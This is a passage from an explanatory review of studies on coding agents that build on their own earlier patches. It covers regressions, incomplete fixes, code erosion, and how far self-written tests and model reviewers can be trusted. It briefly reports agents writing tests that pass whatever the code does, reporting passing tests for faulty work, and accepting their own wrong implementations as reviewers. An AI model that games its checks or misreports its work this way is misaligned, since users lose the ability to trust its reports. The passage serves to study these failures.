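|---|---|---|---|
| Reference code, fresh conversation | 55% | 63% | 65% |
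| Agent's own code, fresh conversation | 56% | 35% | 22% |
| Agent's own code, conversation kept | 55% | 35% | 23% |

The first bug is a check because all three conditions start from the same code, before the agent has changed anything. Their results on that bug are nearly identical. On reference code, the later bugs were slightly easier than the first, so their difficulty can't explain why success fell on the agent's own code.

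Keeping or discarding the conversation made almost no difference on average. The exception was GPT-5.5, whose average rose from 42.2% to 46.8% when it kept the conversation, perhaps because the history recorded what it had changed and why. The experiment didn't test the fourth combination, reference code with a kept conversation, so it can't show whether the old conversation would do more harm than good when the code is correct.

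Attempts to shorten the conversation made the problem worse. When the agent could see the full history of each conversation, switching from reference code to the agent's own code cut success by 33%. The drop was 40% when the harness replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary, and 41% when separate models read and edited files.

The size of the overall drop is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The main results show a fall of 22 points. An appendix breaks down success rates by the benchmark each chain came from, and weighting these by the number of chains gives a fall from about 57% to just under 50%, with no single group falling by more than 11 points. The main results may count bugs the agent never attempted as failures while the appendix leaves them out, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The direction is much better established, since every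 model did worse on its own code under every way of managing the conversation.

Jin and colleagues then examined 663 failures on second and third bugs, from the runs with the full history available. In 318 of them, or 48%, the same model had solved the bug when it started from reference code. They attribute these failures to the earlier patches and call them chain errors. Some of these failures probably happened by chance. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a bug from either starting point, it will succeed on reference code and fail on its own code in a quarter of comparisons. Repeating the runs on reference code would show how many of the 318 arose this way.

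### Patches that change too much or too little

An earlier patch can cause a later failure in two ways. In an overshoot, the agent changes code that the reference fix doesn't touch, and a later fix has to work with those extra changes. In an undershoot, the agent leaves out part of the reference fix, and a later fix depends on the missing part.

GPT-5.5 overshot in DSPy, a library for building programs around language models. While fixing the second bug of a chain, it also changed a file that the reference fix did not change. The third bug required an edit to that file. GPT-5.5 could fix the third bug on reference code, but on its own code four tests that had passed began to fail.

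GPT-5.5's fix for the first bug in Amaranth, a tool for designing digital circuits, was incomplete. It changed only two of the four source files changed in the reference fix. GPT-5.5 then edited the right file for the second bug and broke nothing new, but the target test still failed because it relied on the changes missing from the first fix.

Undershoot is much more common. Among the chain errors that Jin and colleagues could trace to a single file involved in both fixes, omissions outnumbered excess changes by roughly nine to one. But in 40% of the chain errors, the later patch broke tests that had been passing, which can look like the result of an agent changing too much. In another 25% the bug stayed unfixed, and in 34% the agent produced no usable patch or the tests couldn't run.

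Some undershoots are just failed fixes. In a chain from the dataclasses-jsonschema library, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's patch for the second bug contained only a script that reproduced the problem, so the next fix started from code that still had the bug.

Results for whole chains suggest that failures like this cause most of the harm. On their own code with a fresh conversation, the agents solved the third bug 22% of the time and the entire chain 17% of the time, so in about three-quarters of the cases where they solved the third bug, they had also solved the first two. On reference code, they solved the entire chain only slightly more often, 20% of the time. A patch that passes its hidden tests therefore usually seems to leave a good enough base for the next one, although easier chains may account for some of this pattern.

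An agent can do everything requested in the bug report and still count as having undershot. The reference fix may also include an unrequested reorganisation of the code, and a later test may depend on it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some chain failures come from hidden requirements of this kind.

### Why both findings can be right

Sinha and colleagues found that errors in a conversation cause more errors, while Jin and colleagues found that discarding the conversation hardly helps. The experiments measured different things, so the results don't conflict.

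In the running-sum task, an error could persist only in the conversation, and the scoring counted only new errors. In the bug chains, an inherited error in the code could make the next fix fail even if the agent made no new mistake. Starting a fresh conversation would not have completed GPT-5.5's partial fix in Amaranth.

The running-sum history also contained up to 100 attempts at the same simple operation, many of them wrong, while the history in a bug chain came from work on other bugs and included useful knowledge of the project as well as mistakes. The benefit of that knowledge may have cancelled out the harm from the mistakes. The models in the bug chains were also more recent, and those capable of reasoning used it.

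The cause is more likely to be the conversation when an agent has failed several times at one request, and the files when a new request fails after earlier ones seemed to succeed. Most of the models Adnan and Kuhn tested solved more problems after dropping a failed conversation, which fits the first case. The second case fits the document-editing test by Laban, Schnabel and Neville, where damage built up over 20 edits even though each edit had a new conversation. The evidence for the first case is weaker, because when Liufu and colleagues restored the files after a failed patch, showing their model that patch made little difference.

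### A short diagnostic procedure

A user or developer can apply the same method to a single session.

1. Save the conversation and the current files. Choose tests that cover both the requested change and the behaviour that should stay the same, and run them on the current files.
2. Write one complete request that includes every requirement the user has given and the new test results. Leave out the agent's explanations and its guesses about the cause.
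3. Send the request in the old conversation, working on a copy of the current files. Repeat this several times, starting each run from the same saved point, to check that the agent really does keep failing.
4. Send the same request in a fresh conversation, with another copy of the current files.
5. Send it in a fresh conversation with the last version of the files known to be correct, and replace the test results with results from that version.

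If the agent keeps failing in step 3, the results of the other two steps suggest where the error is:

| Fresh conversation, current files | Fresh conversation, last correct files | Likely location of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly succeeds | Mostly succeeds | The conversation |
| Mostly fails | Mostly succeeds | The files |
| Mostly succeeds | Mostly fails | The conversation; the current files contain useful work |
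| Mostly fails | Mostly fails | Possibly neither; the task may be too hard, or the request or tests may be wrong |

If the agent starts succeeding in step 3, it was probably missing the complete request or the new test results, and it doesn't need a fresh conversation. The tests matter in every step because restarting does not help without results that show whether the code works.

If the last correct version lacks changes that the current request depends on, an undershoot will appear in the supposedly clean files too, unless the user first adds any earlier fixes that passed their tests. With three or four runs per step, only a large difference is informative.

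## Counting what a change breaks, at once and in later requests

When an error persists in the files, regression tests can show how much a change broke. The two common ways to turn the number of broken tests into a rate can rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

### Regressions per patch and per test

The rate per patch is the share of patches that break at least one test that passed before. The rate per test is the share of previously passing tests that the patches break. Suppose two agents each write ten patches, and 100 tests passed before each patch. Agent A breaks 60 tests with one patch and none with the other nine. Agent B breaks two tests with each of four patches and none with the other six.

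| | Patches that broke something | Tests broken | Rate per patch | Rate per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 of 10 | 60 of 1,000 | 10% | 6% |
| Agent B | 4 of 10 | 8 of 1,000 | 40% | 0.8% |

Agent A has a worse failure rate per test but a better one per patch. Its 60 failures may have a single cause, as the 30 failures in the django-14493 example apparently did, while agent B has left at least four separate faults. The rate per patch is therefore a better predictor of how many repairs will follow, while the rate per test is more useful for estimating how much of the program is unusable until those repairs are made.

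### A map from code to tests

Alonso and colleagues report both rates for TDAD, a tool that lists the tests a change might break. Running every test is slow in a large project, and running only the tests next to the changed file misses indirect effects.

TDAD reads a project's Python files without running them and records which functions call each other and which files import each other. It links tests to code mainly by name, so `test_foo.py` goes with `foo.py`. When a file changes, TDAD ranks the tests by how closely they are connected to it, from direct tests of the changed code down to tests that only import the file. TDAD writes the links to a text file. After editing a code file, the agent searches the text file for its name, runs the tests listed there and fixes any failures. TDAD misses connections that arise only while the program runs.

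Alonso and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open model, in a compressed version that runs on consumer hardware. They ran it on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified under three conditions.

| | No extra help | Told to write tests first | Told to write tests first, with the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches written | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Old tests broken | 562 of 9,245 | 799 of 8,040 | 155 of 8,536 |
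| Rate per test | 6.1% | 9.9% | 1.8% |
| Rate per patch | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The map cut the rate per test by 70% but did not lower the rate per patch. Alonso and colleagues put more weight on the rate per test, because a patch that breaks 322 tests is worse than a patch that breaks one.

But two patches account for most of the improvement. Without the map, the agent broke 322 tests on one Astropy task and 80 on another, together 402 of the 562 failures. With the map, it broke 12 tests on the first task and submitted no patch for the second. Across the remaining tasks, the failure rate per test is 1.8% without the map and 1.7% with it. The map may prevent rare patches that break many tests, but two cases are too few to show that it does. The apparent harm from telling the agent to write tests first also depends on a few patches, since four caused 683 of those 799 failures. In a second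 trial, with another small model and 25 tasks, no patch broke anything with or without the map.

The figures also suggest how many fixes this agent would need if it had to keep repairing its own work. Without the map, 55 of its 86 patches left the original issue unsolved, and 26 broke something else. That makes at least 81 remaining or new faults for 86 patches, so m, the average number of faults that each fix leaves behind, is at least 0.94. At that value, one fault leads to an average of about 17 fixes. The calculation assumes that every later repair goes like the first attempt and that nobody discards a bad patch, so it illustrates a risk with small models more than it predicts how many fixes they would need.

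### Broken old behaviour and missing new behaviour

A patch can fail because it breaks something that worked before or because the new feature doesn't work. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) separates these two failures for seven agents on 199 tasks. Each task extends or reorganises Scorch, a compiler that turns operations on tensors (arrays of numbers) into fast code. Many of the features use code shared across the compiler, so a small mistake can break seemingly unrelated operations. Scorch's existing tests are likely to catch such mistakes because they use random inputs in many formats.

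The agents wrote their own tests for each new feature, and a run passed only if every old and new test passed. The table shows four of the agents. The figures for GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini come from the paper's failure counts.

| Model | Passed everything | Broke an old test | Failed only new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65% | 16% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 27% | 30% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 36% | 28% | 36% |
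| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 45% | 24% |

GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini passed about equally often, but Gemini's patches broke old behaviour in almost half of all runs. GPT-5.3-Codex more often left the old behaviour intact and failed to deliver the feature. A missing feature is usually easier to deal with than broken old behaviour for someone who has to continue from the result.

In 19 of GPT-5.5's 82 failures, all of its own new tests passed but an old test broke. A developer who ran only those new tests would have accepted the patches.

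The evidence on new behaviour is weaker than the evidence on old behaviour, because an agent can write tests that pass whatever the code does. Two language models reviewed the runs and found such tests in about a quarter of Qwen3-Coder's. The task descriptions told the agents not to run the test suite, their main means of catching regressions. The same agents would probably break less than the table shows if they could run the old tests.

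### Security over several turns

A change can make a program less secure without breaking any ordinary test. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) rewrote each of 792 programming tasks with security tests as three-message conversations that end with the same requirements. Claude Opus 4 wrote code that was both correct and secure 51.9% of the time when given a single message and 40.0% of the time when given three.

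Most of that drop comes from lost correctness. The share of programs that worked, secure or not, fell from about 65% to 53%. Among the working programs, the share with a vulnerability rose from about 20% to 25%. Rawal and colleagues ran the tests only after the last message, so the results don't show whether a later change introduced the vulnerability or the first version already had it. Agyekum and Santos checked every version in their Terraform experiment, so it is better evidence that repairs can undo security.

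### Scores on a series of requests

The damage from one patch matters more if later requests build on that patch. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 26 tasks totaling 227 rounds. Each round, or turn, is a new request in the same session. Some requests add a feature, and others correct or contradict an earlier request. After each round, hidden tests check the new request and every earlier requirement that still applies.

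Each agent gets two scores. For the first, the harness completes all the earlier rounds with the reference solution, and the agent makes one attempt at the next round. For the second, the agent works through the whole task on its own files. An attempt ends at the first failed round, and every later round counts as failed. The agent makes four attempts and gets credit for a round if any of them passes it.

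| Model | On reference code | On its own files | Tasks completed to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7 | 54.0 | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.4 | 52.4 | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 44.0 | 34.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.9 | 36.2 | 15.4% |

The stopping rule could produce a gap like Opus 4.7's 23 points even if working on its own code did no harm. For example, an agent might have a 77% chance of passing each round of a nine-round task (about the average length), no matter who wrote the earlier code. If it fails the same rounds on every attempt, extra attempts don't help and its second score is about 34%. If success on each attempt is independent, four attempts raise the score to about 70%. Opus 4.7's actual score of 54.0 lies between those figures.

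A better test is whether agents can solve the failed rounds when they start from reference code. Shen and colleagues found that agents solved 57% of them this way. In round 1, where both conditions start from the same files, the rate was only 15%, which shows how often a second try succeeds by luck. By round 7 it had reached 59%. This suggests that the agent's earlier work makes later rounds harder, although the stopping rule may explain part of the rise. The conversation carries over along with the files, so the result can't show which is responsible.

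An early failure doesn't prove that an agent gets worse as it goes. In *StaminaBench*, Sobal, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a web server and then gave them up to 100 further requests, each combining five changes. Without test feedback, the best combination of model and harness passed an average of 6.2 turns before its first failure. An agent with a constant 86% chance of passing each turn, or about 97% for each change, would have the same average.

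*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) has agents carry out all ten requests for a web application, with no fixed stopping rule, and then calculates how far users with different levels of patience would have got. If an agent scores 100%, 60% and 80% on three requests, a user who accepts anything above 50% sees all three, while a user who insists on 70% gives up after the second. The final grade is an average over all such users. The best of the 14 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 0.694 out of 1.

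After each follow-up request, a second agent operates the application in a browser and runs five tests. Three cover the new feature, one checks that it works together with an earlier feature, and one repeats an earlier test. The models did worst at making features work together. The failure rate on the repeated test is not a regression rate, because the earlier feature may never have worked.

### Growing complexity and cost

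Code can also become harder to work with while its tests still pass. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SlopCodeBench*, which has 36 problems divided into 196 stages. The agent builds a program in the first stage and extends it in each later one, starting a new conversation each time. The instructions describe only what the program must do, so the agent has to decide how to organise it. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files and later adds support for five more languages. An agent that scattered rules for Python throughout the program will then have to rewrite much of it.

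Orlanski and colleagues track two signs of untidiness. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion is the extent to which complexity collects in a few large functions:

```
weight of a function = branching × √(lines of code)
erosion = weight of functions with branching above 10 / weight of all functions
```

Branching here means cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. For example, a program might have one 100-line function with 20 paths and ten 16-line functions with three paths each. Its erosion would be 200/320, or 0.63.

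Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of trajectories and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages because the agent added a nearly identical block of code for each new option. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the first and the last, although the agents changed a smaller share of the program. No model completed a whole problem. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests in 14.8% of stages, or 28.1% without the tests repeated from earlier stages. An early mistake can make those repeated tests fail in every later stage.

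Agent code was also about twice as eroded as the code in 473 human-written Python projects, averaging 0.68 compared with 0.34. Erosion grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs, but the steps aren't equivalent because an agent's step adds a whole feature to a young program, while a step in the human projects is the gap between two sampled changes to code that may be years old.

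Asking for cleaner code helped at the start. The table compares a plain prompt with one that lists bad habits to avoid.

| Model | Erosion, plain prompt | Erosion, clean-code prompt | Stages passed, plain prompt | Stages passed, clean-code prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

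The code started cleaner but still deteriorated from stage to stage, except with GPT-5.4, whose code improved slightly. This prompt and another that asked for a written plan first raised the cost per stage by 12% on average.

None of the three models passed more of the later stages after a large cut in erosion, which suggests that untidy code isn't the main reason those stages fail. But the prompt may have distracted the agents from the requirements, which could have hidden a benefit. The experiment also has no runs on reference code, so we can't tell how much of the failure in later stages comes from the agent's own earlier code and how much from harder requests.

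### Untidy code or broken behaviour

Two studies gave agents the same later task, starting from either human-written or agent-written code. Their results conflict on whether agent-written code that passes its tests is a worse starting point than human-written code.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, took existing benchmark tasks and emptied the functions involved, leaving only their names and inputs. An agent rewrote those functions from a description. The researchers kept its version only if it passed all the tests of old behaviour and did not already fix the issue in the original task. The agent then tried to fix that issue twice, once starting from its own version and once from the developers' version. This method, called CodeThread, rules out broken tests as an explanation for any difference between the two attempts, at least for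 behaviour that the tests cover.

In 16 comparisons, covering four models on four benchmarks, the agents did worse on agent code than on human code in 12, better in three and equally well in one. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Pooling the paper's full results gives about 2,560 pairs of runs and an average drop of about five points. In 454 pairs, only one of the two runs succeeded, and 64% of the time it was the run on human code.

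This seems to support the view that agents write code that is harder to build on, but the usual measures of untidiness, the complexity and length of the agent's first version, did not predict which version would lead to a successful fix. The clearest predictor in that code was a difference from the human code in how it checked inputs or handled errors, such as substituting a default value where the human code would raise an error. When the agent's version differed in this way, the odds that only the human code led to a successful fix were 1.8 times as high.

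Patel and colleagues then used a language model to trace failures on agent code to any differences in the rewritten functions. The model linked the failing test to such a difference in only 21% of the 262 cases it examined, so most of the gap remains unexplained. The researchers also left out cases where the agent's rewrite had already fixed the next issue, which makes agent code look somewhat worse than it is.

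Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, built 100 series of three requests from the histories of 50 Python projects and ran five coding systems on them, with two models each. They ran the second and third requests in each series twice, once on the developers' earlier changes and once on the agent's own. They did not require the earlier code to pass its tests. Each run used a new conversation, so damage could carry over only through the files.

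The agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer of these later requests when working on their own code. On the first request, where both runs start from the same files, they completed 1.8 points more in that run, so chance doesn't explain the loss. The next table counts a request only if the agent completes it and leaves all the tests from earlier requests passing.

| State of the agent's own code at the start | Later requests | Success on developers' code | Success on agent's own code |
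|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Fails a test from an earlier request | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all tests from earlier requests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Two-thirds of the later requests started from code that already failed an earlier test. The agents almost never repaired those failures, which is unsurprising because they couldn't see the tests and nobody had asked them to. The old faults also interfered with the new work. When judged only on the new request, the agents did 7.6 points worse on this code than on the developers' code.

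When the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. Pan and colleagues also removed the few requests that earlier changes had already completed and some that they couldn't check. The agents then did 2.7 points better on their own code, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better. On the new request alone they did 1.1 points worse, and the interval extends to 3.8 points worse, so the code itself could still make them do slightly worse. Size, complexity and the number of dependent functions did not predict which of the agent's changes would hinder the next request.

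A coding agent can spread a fault by copying its own earlier code. In one case, Claude Code with a DeepSeek model was working on a library that reads lists of code changes, and had to add a function that accepts text. Its function lost the line endings when it split the text into lines, so the hidden tests failed. The next request was to let another part of the library accept text too. The agent copied the faulty method and failed again when it started from its own code, but used the correct method and passed when it started from the developers' code.

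The two studies differ in what they held fixed:

| | Patel and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent code passes earlier tests | Always | In about a third of cases |
| Link between the two pieces of work | Same functions | Same file in 61% of cases |
| Average effect of starting from agent code | About 5 points worse | 14 points worse overall; no clear loss if earlier tests pass |

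The two studies may disagree because the next fix in the experiment by Patel and colleagues always involved the functions that the agent had just rewritten. Any untested difference in those functions was therefore likely to matter. The later requests in the other study often involved different code, so such a difference could go unnoticed.

Broken earlier behaviour is a better-supported explanation for most of the harm than untidy code. It fits the ChainSWE result that a patch which passes its tests usually leaves a good enough base for the next one. Neither controlled study found that untidiness, as measured by standard metrics, predicts failure. But both studies used series of only two or three requests. Erosion in SlopCodeBench built up over as many as eight stages, so untidy code may still matter in longer projects.

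A change can also pass its tests and still be incomplete. One request in the study by Pan and colleagues was to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which no longer has a function called `xrange`. The developers defined the name again for the whole file, while the agent replaced it only in the places that the task used. The agent's change was adequate for the code it had been given, and both versions passed the tests for that request and the next one. By the third request, the file contained newer code by the developers that relied on their definition of `xrange`, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version.

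## Checking each change before building on it

If broken behaviour causes most of the harm to later requests, checking each change before starting the next should prevent much of that harm. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested this in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* with BOBA-Bench, a set of 280 chains from 140 Python projects. Each chain has 20 requests, compared with about three in ChainSWE.

### Twenty requests without a verdict

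Each request comes from a stretch of a project's history in which the developers changed both the program and its tests. Cuadron and Gupta screened these changes by running the new tests before and after each one, as in SWE-bench. A language model then used those tests to write a description of the required behaviour, without seeing the developers' code. Three models from different companies had to accept the description as sufficient.

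The agent receives one request at a time, in a fresh conversation, with the files as they were at the end of the previous request. When it submits its work, hidden tests check whether the code meets the new request and the earlier ones, as in EvoCode-Bench. The agent never sees the results, and it receives the next request even if the code is broken.

Ten models made eight attempts at each chain. On average, 51% of the attempts ended with code that passed every hidden test, but only about 39% did so without a silent miss or a regression along the way. The table shows results for four of the models.

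| Model | Final code passes every test | No failure at any request | At least one regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 56% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53% | 39% | 35% |
| Kimi K3 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 28% | 42% |

A low failure rate per request is enough to explain the middle column. As long as a chain had no failures, the models failed the next request about 3% to 6% of the time. At those rates, 54% (0.97^20) to 29% (0.94^20) of chains would get through 20 requests without a failure, close to the actual range of 56% to 28%. The failure rate rose only slightly between the first five requests and the last five, so the agents did not get much worse at working on sound code.

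The final scores are 10 to 15 points higher than the middle column because agents occasionally repaired an earlier fault. Of the 12,401 tests that began to fail during the first attempts, 27% passed again later, usually within two requests. Of the 1,697 chains with a failure, 360 passed every test at the end.

The failures were concentrated in particular requests. On the first attempt, all ten models failed 44 of the chains and all ten completed another 46, whereas independent failures would have produced fewer than one chain of each kind. When two models both failed a chain, they first failed at the same request 45% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. A different model will therefore often have trouble with the same request. Changing the harness didn't help either. When four of the models ran 58 of the chains in three other harnesses, none completed more chains than before.

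### Breaking the work of an earlier request

In 44% of first failures, the agent broke something that had worked before. Most of these regressions (85%) affected behaviour from an earlier request in the same chain, typically three requests back. The agent had written that code itself, in a conversation it could no longer see.

GPT-5.6 did this in Cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 was for three decorators, which are labels written above a function, to turn functions into commands. Two of them had to register a command even when used alone. Request 9 was for a way to stack all three on one function. GPT-5.6 searched the project's history for existing behaviour to preserve and found that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit". That commit was its own work on request 8, but GPT-5.6 concluded that there was nothing to preserve and redesigned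 the decorators so that the two no longer registered a command on their own. The new test passed, but two hidden tests from request 8 failed for the rest of the chain.

That patch would have passed if only the new feature had been tested. Likewise, in 38.5% of all first failures, every test of the new request passed and only older tests failed.

Old tests can also mislead an agent if nobody updates them. In lkml, a library for a data-modelling language, the change for request 2 removed a colon from the output in certain cases, but the project's visible tests still required it. Request 4 was only for a new function to write lists, but Claude Fable 5 saw the old tests failing and put the colon back. All the visible tests then passed, but the behaviour from requests 2 and 3 was broken until request 7.

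### Who wrote the code and whether it works

Earlier code could cause failures because of who wrote it or because it was incorrect, so Cuadron and Gupta next separated these two possible causes. To test authorship, they had each of eleven models attempt the same request starting from the developers' code and from its own code, which the model had rewritten until the code passed the hidden tests for every earlier request.

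The ten models in the main benchmark averaged a 94.5% success rate when building on the developers' code and 93.6% when building on their own. Across all eleven models, results on agent code ranged from 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better than on the developers' code. This agrees with Pan, Zhang and colleagues' finding that agent code is a good enough base if it passes the earlier tests.

Two choices may make agent code look slightly better than it is. Each model failed to produce a working starting point in 40 to 64 of the 140 projects, so the comparison leaves out many of the harder ones. Cuadron and Gupta also removed 14 chains in which a model failed a hidden test on its own code but passed it on the developers' code, because the test depended on details of the developers' code that no request had mentioned. Removing them makes the grading fairer, but a real user could run into the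 same problem.

To test correctness, the researchers had five models continue after a silent miss and counted only failures of the next request's own tests. The average failure rate rose from 9% after a successful request to 27% after a miss. Requests that follow a miss also tend to be harder. To account for this, three of the models attempted the same requests again on the developers' code.

| Failure rate on the next request | Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
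|---|---|---|---|
| After a request that passed | 3.8% | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| After a silent miss | 21.8% | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| Same requests as after a miss, on the developers' code | 13.1% | 13.5% | 5.6% |

Comparing the last two rows removes the difference in difficulty. In that comparison, the broken code raises the failure rate by about 9 points for Fable 5, 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 19 for Kimi K3. The result for Fable 5 is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 points better on the broken code to 20 points worse.

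The runs after a miss kept the old conversation, while the runs on the developers' code started a new one. This difference probably matters little, because when three models got a fresh conversation with the same broken files, none did measurably better, and Fable 5 did 4 points worse. As in ChainSWE, most of the harm came from the broken files rather than the old conversation.

Success rates were lower still when more of the earlier requests were failing. Claude Opus 5 completed 96% of requests when no earlier request was failing, 86% when two were and 61% when three or more were. Difficult chains of requests also accumulate more failures, so the broken code doesn't explain all of that decline.

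### Tests the agent writes for itself

The agents in BOBA-Bench tested their own work before 97% of their submissions, but a passing run did little to predict whether a submission was correct. Submissions that followed a passing run failed their hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Of the silent misses, 59% came after a passing run.

Testing was still useful despite these figures, because the agents could fix any fault their tests caught before submitting. But when an agent finishes by reporting that all tests pass, the user has almost no extra reason to trust the work. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) found a similar pattern on SWE-bench. Among the tasks each agent consistently failed, its own tests had passed at some point in 81% of cases for Claude Code and 100% for Codex.

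One likely reason is that an agent writes its tests and its code from the same understanding of the request. If it misreads a requirement, both contain the same mistake. Tests written only from the description might avoid this, so Cuadron and Gupta asked four models to write some. These suites caught 13% to 84% of wrong implementations, depending on the model, though this range is rough because it comes from only 7 to 20 projects per model. Only 30% to 56% of the suites accepted the developers' correct code.

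Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error on a larger scale in *SWEPATCHTEST*. They asked agents to write tests for 619 reported issues in ten programming languages, then ran the tests on 82,579 patches that other agents had written. The official tests had already labelled each patch correct or wrong.

| Model | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Every verdict right |
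|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

The last column gives the share of issues for which the tests reproduced the problem, accepted the reference patch and judged every other patch correctly. This standard is strict because each issue has about 133 patches. Tests that judged each patch correctly 99% of the time, independently, would meet it for only about 26% of issues. The first two columns are more useful for someone with one patch to check.

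Suppose 90 of 100 patches are correct. At GPT-5.6's rates, the tests would reject about 9 of the 10 wrong patches but accept only 45 of the 90 correct ones. A pass would be good evidence that a patch works, but only about one in six failures would come from a wrong patch. Lu and colleagues removed the easier issues from their set, so tests for ordinary requests are probably more accurate.

One of their examples comes from Caddy, a web server whose users can set default network addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but GPT-5.6's test didn't, so it accepted a patch that the official tests reject. GPT-5.6's test also required an error message for an empty setting, so it rejected a patch that the official tests accept. The issue mentioned neither the order nor the empty setting, so the official labels are debatable here too.

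Feedback from bad tests can leave a repair agent worse off than no feedback. *ExecCritic* (2026) gave a trained repair agent feedback from tests written by a separate model. The agent solved 68.3% of SWE-bench Verified without feedback and 72.6% with tests from a model trained to write them. That was 8.0 points more than with tests from the untrained version, which implies that the untrained model's tests lowered the agent's success rate to about 64.6%. With the benchmark's own target tests, the agent solved 77.6%.

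### Tests written by people

Human-written tests also let wrong patches through. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks and looked for patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix. Two of the researchers then reviewed the differences. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests, and errors in the program that reads the test results. Together, these faults had led two SWE-bench leaderboards to count 345 wrong patches as passing.

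One of the 36 tasks comes from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. A function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values had to handle missing data. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. The patch passed the original test, which had missing values in both x and y, but failed when only x had a missing value. A user could find this fault by trying one slightly different input.

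Stricter tests can still misjudge patches. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) examined 90 Django patches that had passed the standard SWE-bench tests. A stronger set of tests rejected 60 and accepted 30. On closer inspection, eight of the 60 rejected patches were correct. Seven of those eight had failed because a test required a detail that the issue never specified, such as the name of a helper function. Three of the 30 accepted patches were wrong, each failing on an input that no test covered.

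The gap can be much larger in specialised software. In *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026), experts reviewed patches for LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers. They judged more than 60% of the best agent's test-passing patches invalid, often even though the agent had found the right place to edit.

### Reviews by other models

A second model could review each change instead. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models pairs of implementations, one correct and one wrong, that the same author had written for the same request. The models judged each implementation separately and could write and run tests. They were right 53% of the time.

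| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% |

For a reviewer that guesses, the two error rates add up to 100%, however strict it is. For GPT-6 Astra they add up to 99%, so it could barely tell good code from bad, despite its strictness. Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer, with a total of 85%. The GPT models also accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of those by other models.

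This is a hard test for reviewers, because an agent had already judged every wrong implementation good enough to submit. Reviewers may do better on code with more obvious faults. They also do better with more information. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), a model performed strongly when it could compare a patch with the correct fix and read the target tests, but a user who already had both would rarely need the reviewer.

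### Telling the agent that it failed

Cuadron and Gupta then added the missing check themselves. Whenever hidden tests failed after one of the first 19 requests, the agent got one repair round before the next request. It received the description again in a fresh conversation, with a message that external verification had failed but no details of what was wrong.

The repair rounds raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models it was small enough to be due to chance. But the repair rounds also added 47 to 294 model calls per chain, and the share of chains with a regression rose by 3 to 9 points.

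Some of the gain may come from the second attempt itself rather than from being told that the first one failed, because no comparison group retried the same request without that information. *Trace2Eval* (2026), which tests agents on tasks from real coding sessions, included such a comparison. A second pass without guidance improved the work a little, and one with a specific diagnosis improved it much more.

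A successful repair also seemed to make the next request less likely to fail. In a related experiment with five models, the agent received the message once, in the same conversation, and repaired 29% to 45% of its misses. The models failed the next request 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair, compared with 23% to 31% after an unsuccessful one. The repaired faults may also have been in easier chains, which would explain part of this difference.

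The message works much better if it names the failing tests, even when the agent can't read those tests. The next table shows the share of misses that the agent repaired after each kind of message.

| Model and conversation | Bare message, once | Failing tests named, once | Bare message, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, same conversation | 30% | 46% | 44% after three rounds |
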